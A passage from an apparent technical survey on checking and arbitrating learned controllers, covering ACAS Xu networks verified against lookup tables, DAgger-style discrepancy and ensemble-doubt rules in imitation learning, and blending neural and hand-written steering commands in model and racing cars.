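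The five networks are among the 45 public ones from the 2010s, which researchers still use as a standard test, and not the ones Christensen and colleagues trained in 2026. Boniol and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the narrow, intricate regions in which turns are necessary. That probably explains the larger part of it, since Damour and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own networks. Some of the mismatch may also come from the tables. Those that Boniol and colleagues used have ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation, while the networks cover nine, so the networks may have learned from a different version. Jia and Rinard (2021) report in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* that they asked the developers for the data behind the public networks and were told it could not be released for regulatory reasons.

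For the 2026 networks, the published coverage is an average over all advisories, but it still limits the error rate in the dangerous region. If 5% of HCAS grid points called for a turn, at most 7% of those could be errors, because errors make up only 0.35% of all points. For VCAS, the same calculation allows up to 45%. The Safety Net corrects all of these errors, so their distribution across advisories affects safety only if someone uses the networks without the stored exceptions or checks them on only a sample of inputs. A random sample would consist mostly of harmless situations.

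### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues also show that the table can shrink without approximation. They number the values of each input, which gives every grid point a 30-bit address. A binary decision diagram tests these bits in turn, following a branch at each test until it reaches an advisory. Where two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once. Many branches merge because large regions of the table have the same advisory. The diagram's size also depends on the order of the tests. For one table, a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

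The result matches the table at every grid point. Each of the five tables has almost 90 million grid points and takes up 944 MB, while its diagram takes up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that much of this reduction comes from leaving out the scores. A table of the advisories alone would take up about 94 MB, and the diagram is 34 to 52 times smaller than that.

The diagrams are also fast. On a BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, a lookup took 7.4 microseconds on average and 5.8 milliseconds at worst. The older networks took 514 microseconds on average and 16.4 milliseconds at worst. On a programmable chip, the slowest diagram lookup took 2.2 microseconds.

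The diagrams have a serious limitation in that they work only for a single intruder. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores from each encounter before it chooses an advisory, and the diagrams no longer contain scores. The 2026 Safety Nets have the same limitation because Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to output only the winning advisory, which made them more accurate. The older networks do output scores.

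For a single intruder, the diagram looks like the better design because it needs no training or list of exceptions and has a shorter worst-case time. Boniol and colleagues report that a Safety Net for one table takes 65 MB or more, but that figure comes from an earlier thesis that held one input constant. Nobody appears to have built both a diagram and one of the new Safety Nets for the same table, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

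### Between the grid points

The Safety Net's guarantee covers only the grid points, and a real aircraft is almost never exactly on one. Christensen and colleagues therefore round every input to a grid point before it reaches the network, an approach Jia and Rinard proposed for these networks in 2021. The network then receives only grid points, and a computer can check all of them. Jia and Rinard ran a network on all 860,672 points of their grid in less than a second. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) observe that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

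Rounding loses information, however. The HCAS grid divides the intruder's direction into 9-degree steps, so rounding can shift it by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a 4.5-degree shift moves the intruder's assumed position about 785 feet sideways, and Bak and Tran count anything closer than 500 feet horizontally as a near mid-air collision. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which nearest-point lookup still avoided collisions effectively, so the error may be tolerable.

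Sources disagree about what the original system does between grid points. Boniol and colleagues write that ACAS Xu takes the nearest point, whereas Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate the scores, and call their own rounding a deliberate deviation. The two methods can give opposite advisories. Suppose higher scores are better, and a left turn scores 10 and a right turn 4 at one grid point, while at the next the left turn scores 5 and the right turn 6. An aircraft 60% of the way to the second point is closer to that point, so rounding gives a right turn. Interpolation scores the left turn at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 and the right turn at 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2, so it gives a left turn. A Safety Net that matches the table at every grid point can therefore still differ from an interpolating system between those points.

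Damour and colleagues used formal proofs to check the network between grid points. They divided the space into 304,000 boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, they used verification programs to try to prove that the network could output only advisories that the table gives for that box. They ran a fast program first, then slower, more exact ones on the remaining boxes. They added any box without a proof to the stored set.

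This guarantee is stronger in one respect, since it holds for every input inside a box, without rounding. But to make the proofs feasible, Damour and colleagues considered only aircraft without vertical separation, flying at constant speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. In the roughly 13% of boxes where the table gives more than one advisory, the proof also accepts any of them. If one corner has a left turn and another a right turn, the network may output either anywhere in the box.

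### When the table is wrong

A Safety Net reproduces the table's mistakes along with its correct advisories. Boniol and colleagues checked their tables against ten rules that Katz and colleagues had written for the networks, and found that the tables break several. One rule forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, but the tables used when the previous advisory was a weak left or weak right turn contain exceptions. These may not be faults, because Katz and colleagues meant that rule for a single network. Someone still has to decide whether the rule or the table is right, because comparing a network with the table can't show which is.

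The more direct test is whether the aircraft collide. Bak and Tran simulated the 45 public networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed conditions favorable to the networks, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Working backwards from collisions, they usually found a starting position that led to one in under a minute.

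A Safety Net would probably prevent some of these collisions and not others. In one case, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network's input jumped by a large amount. The advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, and Bak and Tran suspect the jump as the cause. If the table has the same advisory on both sides of the jump, a Safety Net would issue that advisory instead. In another case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within the system's range, but they still collided. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range. A table with the same range limit would start the turn just as late, and so would a Safety Net that used it.

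Another approach is to try to prove that the whole system is safe, whether or not the network matches the table. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, developed a method that computes every position the two aircraft could reach and checks that none is a collision. Bak and Tran proved safety for networks with rounded inputs, checking for collisions once per second, but only for restricted speeds. One proof covers an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another fixes the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. For an aircraft flying at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found collisions again. Agreement with a table is much easier to establish than safety, but it is evidence of safety only to the extent that the table itself is safe.

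A Safety Net also gives no warning in flight, because all the disagreements were found and corrected on the ground. If a faulty sensor puts the intruder in the wrong place, the system looks up the wrong grid point and issues the correct advisory for that false position. The software can still detect inputs outside the range of the grid by simply checking each value.

### The European regulator's objectives

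The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has published a concept paper on what developers should demonstrate before machine learning flies. Christensen and colleagues match the Safety Net to eleven of its objectives and single out three:

- LM-04 requires a numerical bound on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical theory usually gives bounds too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that the gap here is exactly zero, because the comparison covers every possible grid point.
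- LM-10 requires tests of the trained network against its specification. The table is the specification, and the comparison tests all of it.
- IMP-11 requires the same for the network as it runs in the finished system.

The case for LM-10 is strong because a complete check covers every input. The argument for LM-04 works only if the regulator accepts rounding as part of the specification, because otherwise the situations between grid points are new inputs. For IMP-11, the developers would have to repeat the comparison on the flight computer or an exact simulation of it, because different processors can round the last digit differently, which may change the advisory when two scores are almost equal. Jia and Rinard recommend checking the target implementation directly for this reason, while Christensen and colleagues built and timed their systems on a workstation.

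The researchers argue for this mapping themselves, and EASA has not ruled on it. In June 2026 the agency proposed a new edition of the concept paper that splits LM-04 into a bound developers must give before testing and one they verify afterwards. Christensen and colleagues expect the Safety Net to meet the second requirement, but concede that theoretical bounds are still too loose to meet the first for large networks.

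## Training a controller beside an expert: the discrepancy and doubt rules

Engineers can list all the grid points for a Safety Net but not every image a car's camera might produce, so a driving network has to learn from a sample of situations. In imitation learning, the network (called the novice) learns to copy an expert, which may be a person, a hand-written program or another trained network. During training, the expert can also serve as the reference in an agreement rule.

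In the simplest version, the expert drives, a computer records each situation with the expert's command, and the novice learns to reproduce the commands. But a good expert makes few mistakes, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. When the novice drifts off the expert's path, it reaches situations that aren't in the recordings, makes more mistakes and drifts further.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly a novice's errors can accumulate. A novice that errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps on its own. If ε is instead its error rate in the situations it brings about itself, the expected number is Tε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 errors in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

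Their experiments with two video games show the problem. In a kart racing game where the expert was a human player, more recorded laps didn't help the novice because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that could read the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a novice that ended up right against one often stayed stuck there.

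### DAgger and its coin toss

The novice therefore has to act during training, so that an expert can correct the mistakes it makes. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), does this in rounds. The novice acts, the expert gives the command it would have chosen in each situation the novice reached, and the novice retrains on all the data collected so far.

An early novice often performs too badly to reach any useful situation, so DAgger can choose between the two controllers at random, applying the expert's command at each step with probability β and the novice's otherwise. If β halves every round, the expert makes all the decisions in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third. In the Mario game, the novice got slightly further with this schedule (3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,250) than with full control from the second round on (2,980).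 In the kart race, the novice had full control from the second round and stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

The coin toss is dangerous because it doesn't depend on what the novice is about to do. If β is 0.25 and the novice steers towards a cliff, the command goes through three times in four. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a real car can't be reset this way.

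### The discrepancy rule

The discrepancy rule replaces the coin toss with an agreement rule that uses the expert as both the reference and the fallback. Training is meant to collect data, so the objection that such a machine does no better than its reference matters less here. Small deviations take the machine slightly off the expert's path, where the novice learns from the expert's commands how to get back.

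Applied literally, the rule needs the expert's command at every step, which is a lot of work if the expert is a person. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) therefore trained a second network to predict whether the novice's steering would differ from the expert's by more than the tolerance. Their method, SafeDAgger, hands control to the expert when this network predicts a difference above the tolerance, and adds only those situations to the training data.

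The test of SafeDAgger used a racing simulator. The expert was a rule-based program that read positions, speeds and distances directly from the simulator, while the novice had only a camera image. The tolerance was 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, and about 22% of the initial training examples exceeded it. After only ordinary imitation learning, the novice drove poorly by itself but perfectly with the classifier, which gave the expert control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the novice also drove perfectly by itself. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples.

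The classifier can be wrong, however. It uses features that the novice's own network extracts from the image, so both the classifier and the novice could miss an obstacle that those features don't capture. Zhang and Cho also measured only the difference in steering, so a novice that failed to brake for a car ahead could still count as safe.

### Ensemble variance as a second test

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) criticise the fixed tolerance of the exact discrepancy rule. A deviation that is harmless on an open road may be fatal beside a wall. Ideally the tolerance would shrink near danger, but the arbiter has no information about which states are dangerous.

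They use familiarity instead. Experts usually keep well away from danger, so a situation unlike any in the training data is more likely to be close to danger. To measure familiarity, they train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Training brings the networks' outputs together where there is plenty of data but doesn't constrain them elsewhere, so there they scatter. The novice's command is the mean of the outputs, and its doubt is their variance, σ².

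The doubt rule lets the novice act only if its doubt is below a limit χ. EnsembleDAgger requires both rules to hold:

- if ‖a_novice − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ, apply the novice's command;
- otherwise, apply the expert's.

Suppose three networks steer a car, the expert's command is 2.0 degrees in every case, and the limits are 1 degree for the gap and 0.5 degrees for the spread. (The spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.)

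| Case | Network outputs | Mean | Gap | Spread | Discrepancy rule alone | Doubt rule alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | Novice | Novice | Novice |
| Chance match | −2.1, 2.9, 7.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.08 | Novice | Expert | Expert |
| Confident mistake | −5.2, −5.0, −4.8 | −5.0 | 7.0 | 0.16 | Expert | Novice | Expert |
| Scattered and wrong | −9.0, −5.0, −1.0 | −5.0 | 7.0 | 3.27 | Expert | Expert | Expert |

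Even where the novice has no data, its outputs sometimes fall near the expert's by chance. The car would then steer within a degree of the expert's command. An exact match would do no harm at that step, but the remaining 0.9-degree difference may be unsafe in an unfamiliar place. The doubt rule in effect cuts the tolerance to zero wherever the networks' outputs scatter.

The doubt rule isn't enough by itself either. In the confident mistake, it would let the car steer 7 degrees away from the expert's command. Networks trained on the same data can all learn the same error, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes, and their outputs then lie close together.

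Menda and colleagues want the permitted gap to shrink steadily as doubt grows, which two fixed limits only approximate. They also tried making the permitted gap inversely proportional to doubt. For example, if the permitted gap is 0.2 divided by the spread, both in degrees, a spread of 0.2 permits a gap of 1 degree and a spread of 0.4 permits 0.5 degrees. If the familiar bend had a spread of 0.4, the two fixed limits would still accept its gap of 0.6 degrees, but the shrinking limit would reject it. This formula needs a cap, since a spread of 0.01 would permit a gap of 20 degrees. Menda and colleagues chose the fixed limits because they are easier to interpret.

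The weak point is the assumption that familiar places are safe. A robot that has to pass through a narrow doorway on every run has plenty of data from the doorway, so its doubt is low there, even though a small error there causes a collision. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

### Failures during training and final performance

The clearest safety results come from a simulated pendulum, with a hand-written control law as the expert and ten networks as the novice. A training run counted as a failure if the pendulum reached a state from which the expert could not bring it to rest at its target. Menda and colleagues ran six rounds of training and repeated the experiment 30 times for each rule.

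There were no failures under the doubt rule in these 180 runs. The discrepancy rule led to failures at both tolerances tested. The tighter tolerance led to fewer, but it slowed learning. The doubt rule let the novice act in a much smaller set of states, yet the novice learned faster. A map shows that these states clustered around the training data, which may explain the faster learning, since the novice could expand outwards from what it knew. Under the discrepancy rule, the states where the novice could act were scattered, and some lay in dangerous regions where it matched the expert by chance.

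The second task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and the expert was a controller, or policy, trained by reinforcement learning. The task has no failure condition, so the researchers compared the joint score of novice and expert during training with the novice's score alone. For the same loss in the joint score, the doubt rule produced a better novice than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules always improved the joint score, but produced a slightly better novice than the doubt rule alone at only one of the five settings.

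The experiments support the doubt rule fairly well, at least in simulation. The argument about confident mistakes supports requiring both rules more strongly than the novice's final performance does.

Their earlier method, *DropoutDAgger* (2017), combined the two tests. It runs a single network many times with random parts switched off, and lets the novice act if enough of the resulting commands, say 60%, lie within the tolerance of the expert's command. On HalfCheetah, again with a trained expert, this kept the joint score at the expert's level during training, while the discrepancy rule did not. In another task, a simulated car had to leave a room. The expert was a hand-written controller that received the car's exact position, while the novice received only noisy distance readings. Both rules were safe there, but the novice learned less under the discrepancy rule.

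### What robot learning has kept since

None of these methods is still used in its original form. Many robots in 2026 run large pretrained models that turn images and a spoken or written instruction into movements, and a person often corrects them by remote control. The discrepancy rule needs a command from that person at every step, which is impractical, so most newer methods have dropped it. The doubt rule has lasted longer. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method in which the robot asks for help when the members of an ensemble disagree or when its estimated chance of completing the task is low.

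Kobayashi (2025), in *CubeDAgger*, tried EnsembleDAgger with a human expert, who used a hand controller to make a four-legged robot scoop up balls with a net. The novice took over early and moved wrongly. Under the discrepancy rule, the expert could regain control only by disagreeing strongly with the novice, so they exaggerated their commands. When control suddenly switched back, the robot carried out the exaggerated command and in some cases hit a wall. This was a single trial, but the incentive to exaggerate follows from the rule.

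Kobayashi's CubeDAgger keeps the ensemble and the expert's continuous input but replaces the switch with a weighted compromise between the ensemble's commands and the expert's. The expert's weight grows when the networks are unsure or their commands differ greatly from the expert's. After 30 minutes of training, the robot scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. In simulations with trained policies as experts, the compromise produced more robust novices than EnsembleDAgger with a tight tolerance, and lost less performance during training than EnsembleDAgger with a loose tolerance.

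*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) measures familiarity without an ensemble. It computes a tube around the states that the expert usually visits and lets the novice act freely when it is well inside the tube. The experts were trained policies in simulation. On HalfCheetah, the novice needed fewer handovers than with EnsembleDAgger before it mastered the task (84 against 109 in one count, about 31 against 66 in another), but its final score was lower, at 9,135 against 10,790. The method also requires an estimate of how far into the task the robot is, because the tube changes with time.

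In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) object that a doubt score depends on the network that produces it, so engineers may have to reset its limit after every round of training. They use a separate model to estimate task progress from camera images, and call the expert when progress falls or stalls. On four tasks with a real robot arm and a human expert, average success rose from 49% to 64% after two rounds. ThriftyDAgger reached 53%, and a method that uses the policy's own training error as its doubt score reached 55%. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so chance could explain the gaps. The progress signal also reacts only after something has gone wrong, so it is unsuitable where the first mistake could be dangerous.

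*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement in a new way, to judge whether a robot handed control to the expert too early. The robot asks for help when the internal features of its model look too unfamiliar. After the expert takes over, the model keeps computing commands but doesn't carry them out. If these match the expert's first few commands, and the expert didn't have to undo the robot's last movement, the handover probably came too early, and the method raises the limit on unfamiliarity for the next attempt. Timing made a large difference in one simulated drawer task. With the same amount of expert data, success after training was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80. The expert in these simulations was a task-specific stand-in for a person.

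Recent methods also still use disagreement within the novice. *WISER-RL* (2026) samples several commands from one policy, smooths their disagreement with a running average, and hands control to a GPT model when the average crosses a limit. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) detects uncertainty in the component that chooses between specialised parts of the network.

### After training ends

The discrepancy rule is usually dropped after training, because the expert is no longer present. Zhao and colleagues test their trained policies without assistance, and Kobayashi removes the expert's command from the compromise, which then depends only on the networks. The monitors that Li and colleagues describe for robots in service also mostly work without a second controller, for instance by checking whether a policy's consecutive commands are consistent.

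SafeDAgger is the main exception, because Zhang and Cho also propose using its classifier in everyday driving, with a human or a program ready to take over. The classifier only predicts disagreement, and the car never computes the actual discrepancy. Their expert also read the simulator's exact state, which no real car can do. To keep using a true discrepancy rule after training, engineers need a reference controller that can run on the machine's own sensors.

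## A model car that blends a neural network with a lane-following program

An arbiter can average two commands instead of choosing between them. Researchers at Vanderbilt University took this approach with DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) describes the car, which cost $518 and carries a webcam and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

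Both controllers use the same camera images. The learned controller is a neural network adapted from an Nvidia design. It takes an image and the car's speed, and outputs a steering angle from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. It was trained on 6,000 images from laps driven by a person.

The reference is a hand-written program that looks for the lines on either side of the track. If it finds both, it steers straight ahead. If it finds only one, it steers 30 degrees away from that line. If it finds neither, it stops the car. The program labelled 89.6% of 3,000 test images correctly.

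Such a crude reference would work poorly with an agreement rule. If the network steers 15 degrees through a gentle bend, its command differs by 15 degrees from the nearest one the reference can give, so an arbiter with a tolerance of 5 degrees would always reject it. The reference isn't a dependable fallback either. In ten laps at 0.65 metres per second, it left the track in the bends 10 times, compared with 8 times for the network. At 0.35 metres per second or less, the reference did so only once.

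### Why average the commands?

The Simplex architecture switches outright to a safe controller. In an earlier paper on the car, *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues object that Simplex offers no way to combine two unverified controllers.

Ramakrishna and colleagues' other reason is that an abrupt switch can itself do harm. They give the example of a pacemaker, which they credit to *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009). If one controller paces the heart at 65 beats per minute and the other at 120, a sudden switch can make the patient dizzy. In a car, passengers feel a sudden change of speed as a jerk.

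An agreement rule also switches abruptly, but if the two outputs diverge gradually, the jump is only about as large as the tolerance. A jump of 1 degree in a car's steering hardly matters. Abrupt switching is a bigger problem in designs that let the two outputs differ widely before they switch.

DeepNNCar's arbiter instead computes

u = W_L·u_L + W_R·u_R, with W_L + W_R = 1,

where u_L and u_R are the learned and reference commands and W_L and W_R are their weights. If the network steers 10 degrees right, the reference steers 30 degrees right and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the car steers 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 degrees right. Outright switching is the special case in which one weight is always 1 and the other 0.

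The blended command differs from the reference command by W_L times the gap between the two controllers. With W_L = 0.8, a 7-degree gap puts the blended command 5.6 degrees from the reference, and a 50-degree gap puts it 40 degrees away. An agreement rule keeps the command within the tolerance e of the reference however badly the network fails, whereas blending only reduces the gap by a fixed proportion, so it gives no comparable limit on how far the car can stray from the reference's path.

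### How the car learns its weights

The researchers built two versions. In the simpler one, the network steers alone as long as the two steering commands differ by less than a threshold. When they differ by more, the arbiter blends them, with fixed weights of 0.8 for the network and 0.2 for the lane-following program, and slows the car until they agree again. The weights were tuned by hand through trial and error. The steering still jumps when the difference crosses the threshold, but only a fifth as far as it would in a full switch to the lane-following program.

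The other version adjusts its weights with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how good each action has turned out to be in each situation. A situation consists of the current weights, the speed and both steering commands. At each step, the arbiter can raise, lower or keep the network's weight (by 0.05) and raise, lower or keep the speed, which makes nine possible actions. The reward is

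r = v·(1 − t),

where v is the speed and t is 0 if the lane program finds both lines, 0.5 if it finds one and 10 if it finds none. At 0.5 metres per second, the reward is therefore 0.5 in the middle of the track, 0.25 near an edge and −4.5 off the track. The researchers ran five rounds of 1,000 training steps, each starting with equal weights.

The reward has two weaknesses. It does not penalise abrupt commands, although avoiding them was a main reason to blend the controllers. It also depends on the lane program, which is one of the two controllers whose influence it helps to set. When that program finds only one line, it steers as if the car were in a bend, but the reward treats the car as off-centre. A well-placed car in a bend may therefore earn only half the reward.

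After training, the network's weight was usually 0.95 on straights, 0.85 near bends and 0.80 in bends. A more detailed table in the paper lists the weights for each pair of commands. The rows below are for cases where the lane program steered 30 degrees right. The angles are converted from motor signals, and the blended commands are calculated from the weights.

| Network's command | Gap between controllers | Network's weight | Blended command |
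|---|---|---|---|
| 6° left | 36° | 0.95 | 4.2° left |
| Straight ahead | 30° | 0.95 | 1.5° right |
| 12° right | 18° | 0.85 | 14.7° right |
| 24° right | 6° | 0.80 | 25.2° right |

The lane program has the least influence when the two controllers disagree most, which is the reverse of an agreement rule. That may be sensible on this track if most large disagreements came from the lane program's mistakes, but it leaves the car with little protection if the network fails badly. The most extreme disagreements, with one controller at full left and the other at full right, never occurred. Of the 33 pairs of commands in the table, 21 have no learned weights.

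### The track experiments

Ramakrishna and colleagues compared four conditions: the network alone, the lane program alone, the fixed weights and the learned weights. The car drove ten laps with each, at speeds from 0.25 to 0.65 metres per second, while a person counted how often it left the track. They reported that the learned weights reduced these exits by 60% compared with the network alone, and the fixed weights by 40%. The car was also faster with the learned weights, averaging about 0.4 metres per second, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 for the single controllers.

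At 0.65 metres per second, the car with learned weights left the track 3 times, and the network alone left it 8 times in the bends. This difference may be the source of the 60% figure. With so few departures, it could also be due to chance. If both cars were equally likely to leave the track, 11 departures would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the single controllers held a constant speed for all ten laps, while the blended versions kept changing theirs, and the researchers sorted the blended runs into speed groups afterwards. They estimated that the car could manage 0.65 metres per second on a straight but only 0.25 in a bend. A car that slows for bends reaches 0.65 mostly on straights, where staying on the track is easy, whereas the network alone had to take the bends at that speed. Much of the improvement could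 therefore come from slowing for bends rather than from blending. Running the network alone with the same speed control would have separated the two effects.

The experiments also don't test the argument from the pacemaker, because none of the four conditions switches outright between the controllers and the researchers didn't measure how smoothly the car drove. All the reported counts come from the track where the arbiter learned its weights and where some of the network's training images were taken. The track had no obstacles, and the researchers controlled the lighting because reflections made the lane program fail. Blending also raised the time for each decision from about 80 to 130 milliseconds, so at 0.4 metres per second the car travelled about 5 centimetres between commands instead of 3.

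Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend the method only for machines that can tolerate occasional violations of their limits, such as a toy car that sometimes crosses a line.

### When the average hits the obstacle

Averaging two safe commands can cause a crash. Suppose a box stands in the middle of the road, and a car has to steer at least 8 degrees to either side to miss it. The network steers 10 degrees left and the reference 10 degrees right. Either command alone would miss the box, but with equal weights the average is 0 degrees, and the car hits it.

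Unequal weights don't necessarily help. If steering right is positive, the blended command is 10 − 20·W_L degrees, and the car clears the box only if W_L is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. DeepNNCar's W_L of 0.8 steers the car 6 degrees left, so it hits the box.

An agreement rule with a tolerance of 1 degree detects a gap of 20 degrees, rejects the learned command and steers 10 degrees right, so the car avoids the box. But the rule has to act early, because a car that has already moved left may not have room to pass on the right.

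The gradual handover that helps the pacemaker patient is dangerous here, because the steering commands between two safe ways around an obstacle are unsafe. If the network's weight falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, it takes 15 values strictly between 0.9 and 0.1. At 130 milliseconds per step, the car steers towards the box for about two seconds. A gradual change in heart rate is safe because every value between 65 and 120 may be acceptable. Averaging is safe if the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that everything between two safe commands is also safe.

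Robotics researchers know this problem from machines that combine a person's commands with a computer's. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, reports a proof that averaging can turn two safe inputs into a collision, even among stationary obstacles. A related paper, *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), reports that averaging is optimal if the two inputs are close together. But DeepNNCar's fixed-weight version averages only when the two commands are far apart.

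Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) also tested averaging in simulation. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, they used a search algorithm to look for situations in which a robot arm fails. They report that the situations it generated for averaging confirm earlier theoretical findings about the method. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still lists averaging among the most widely used ways of combining a person's commands with a robot's, and warns of the same failure.

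Controllers can also be combined by voting instead of averaging. In *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997), each module votes on every possible action and the arbiter picks the action with the highest total. For example, the network might give left 1 point, right 0.6 and straight ahead −1, while the reference gives left 0.5, right 1 and straight ahead −1. Right wins with 1.6 points, ahead of left with 1.5 and straight ahead with −2. Voting requires more information from each controller than an agreement rule does, because a single steering angle doesn't show how good the alternatives are.

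### Blending since DeepNNCar

A blend can fail even when there is no obstacle if the learned controller has most of the weight. Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, combined a steering network trained by reinforcement learning with model-predictive control, giving the network about 92% of the weight. The simulated car had to return to its path from 25 starting positions with each of five separately trained networks, for a total of 125 runs. The model-predictive controller succeeded in all of them. The network alone failed in three, and the blend failed in the same three.

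Steering was limited to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) either way, and the model-based controller could contribute at most 8% of that, or 1.8 degrees, which is far too little to correct a network that steers fully the wrong way. In the other 122 runs, the blend's typical distance from the path was about 35% smaller than the model-based controller's, so the learned part did help. Tatari proposes lowering the network's weight when the inputs are unfamiliar, but hasn't tested this yet.

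*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) also describes a gradual handover, combining a learned action with a safe fallback instead of switching immediately as Simplex does. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that blending gives smoother commands than switching but is hard to prove safe. The two commands can cancel each other out, and the machine may settle in a state that neither controller was meant to reach. To get a proof, a designer may have to bring in the safe controller earlier than necessary and lose some of the learned controller's advantage.

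### A racing car that learns only the weight

In March 2026, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, moved the learning out of the controllers and into the arbiter. Their simulated racing car has two fixed, hand-written controllers. One, Pure Pursuit, steers towards a point further along a precomputed racing line. The other, Gap Follow, uses a laser scanner to find free space and steers into it. A small neural network sets a single number α between 0 and 1, and the car applies

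u = (1 − α)·u_PP + α·u_GF

to both steering and speed, 30 times a second, where u_PP and u_GF are the commands of Pure Pursuit and Gap Follow.

The network trained by reinforcement learning for 1.2 million steps. Its reward includes progress along the track, speed and completed overtakes, with penalties for coming too close to obstacles, colliding and leaving the track. Unlike DeepNNCar's reward, it also penalises sudden changes in the weight α. While the car is driving, the arbiter smooths α further and uses it only when a slower car is in the way. If the space ahead becomes too small or the sensor data too old, a separate rule stops the car.

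The smoothing delays the steering needed to pass another car. Suppose Pure Pursuit steers straight towards the slower car, Gap Follow steers 10 degrees to one side, and passing requires 8 degrees. α must then reach 0.8. If the smoothing closes a fifth of the remaining difference at each step, α takes 8 steps, or about 0.27 seconds, to rise from 0 to 0.8, even if the network outputs 1 immediately.

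The researchers trained the arbiter on one track and tested it on another, against a planner that simulates several steering angles and picks the best. With normal sensors, the arbiter overtook the slower car in all 10 heats. The planner overtook it in 9 and ran out of time in the other. Neither collided. The one-heat difference is too small to show that the arbiter is better.

The tests with impaired sensors are more informative. The researchers added noise to the laser readings, delayed them by 200 milliseconds and dropped 30% of the scans. In up to 40% of scans, they also replaced 12% of the forward readings with a false distance of 10 centimetres. They ran 30 heats at each setting. Both systems got worse as false readings became more common, but the arbiter's rate of safe overtakes fell more slowly. The planner mostly ran out of time or came too close to an obstacle. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel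 suggest that the planner rejected usable paths because the false readings made them look blocked, while the arbiter relied on summaries of the scan that are less affected by a few bad readings.

The arbiter was slower than the planner on average (32 milliseconds per decision versus 24), but its slowest decision was faster (47 milliseconds versus 62). Both slowest decisions took longer than the 33 milliseconds between commands.

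Elgouhary and El-Wakeel tested the blend only in simulation, on one kind of overtaking manoeuvre. They acknowledge that they didn't test the smoothing, the stopping rule and the other safeguards separately. They also didn't compare blending with switching between the same two controllers, so the advantage over the planner may come from the controllers or the safeguards rather than from blending.

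## Robot decisions overridden by a fixed policy: what frequent disagreement costs

Blending lets both controllers influence every command. An arbiter can instead always apply the reference controller's decision and use the learned controller's proposal only for comparison. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026) tried this in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, using a language model as the learned controller and counting how often the reference controller replaced its proposals.

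Bezerra and Yamazaki's benchmark, CREG, consists of 350 computer-generated scenarios. In each, robots and fixed sensors report on an object such as a gauge, which is either normal or anomalous. Reports can arrive late or contradict each other, and some sources are more reliable than others. After each report, the model estimates how likely each state is. At the end, it proposes a next action, such as "monitor", "verify" or "inspect". Bezerra and Yamazaki tested four small open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, but sent only Qwen2.5-7B's proposals to the arbiter.

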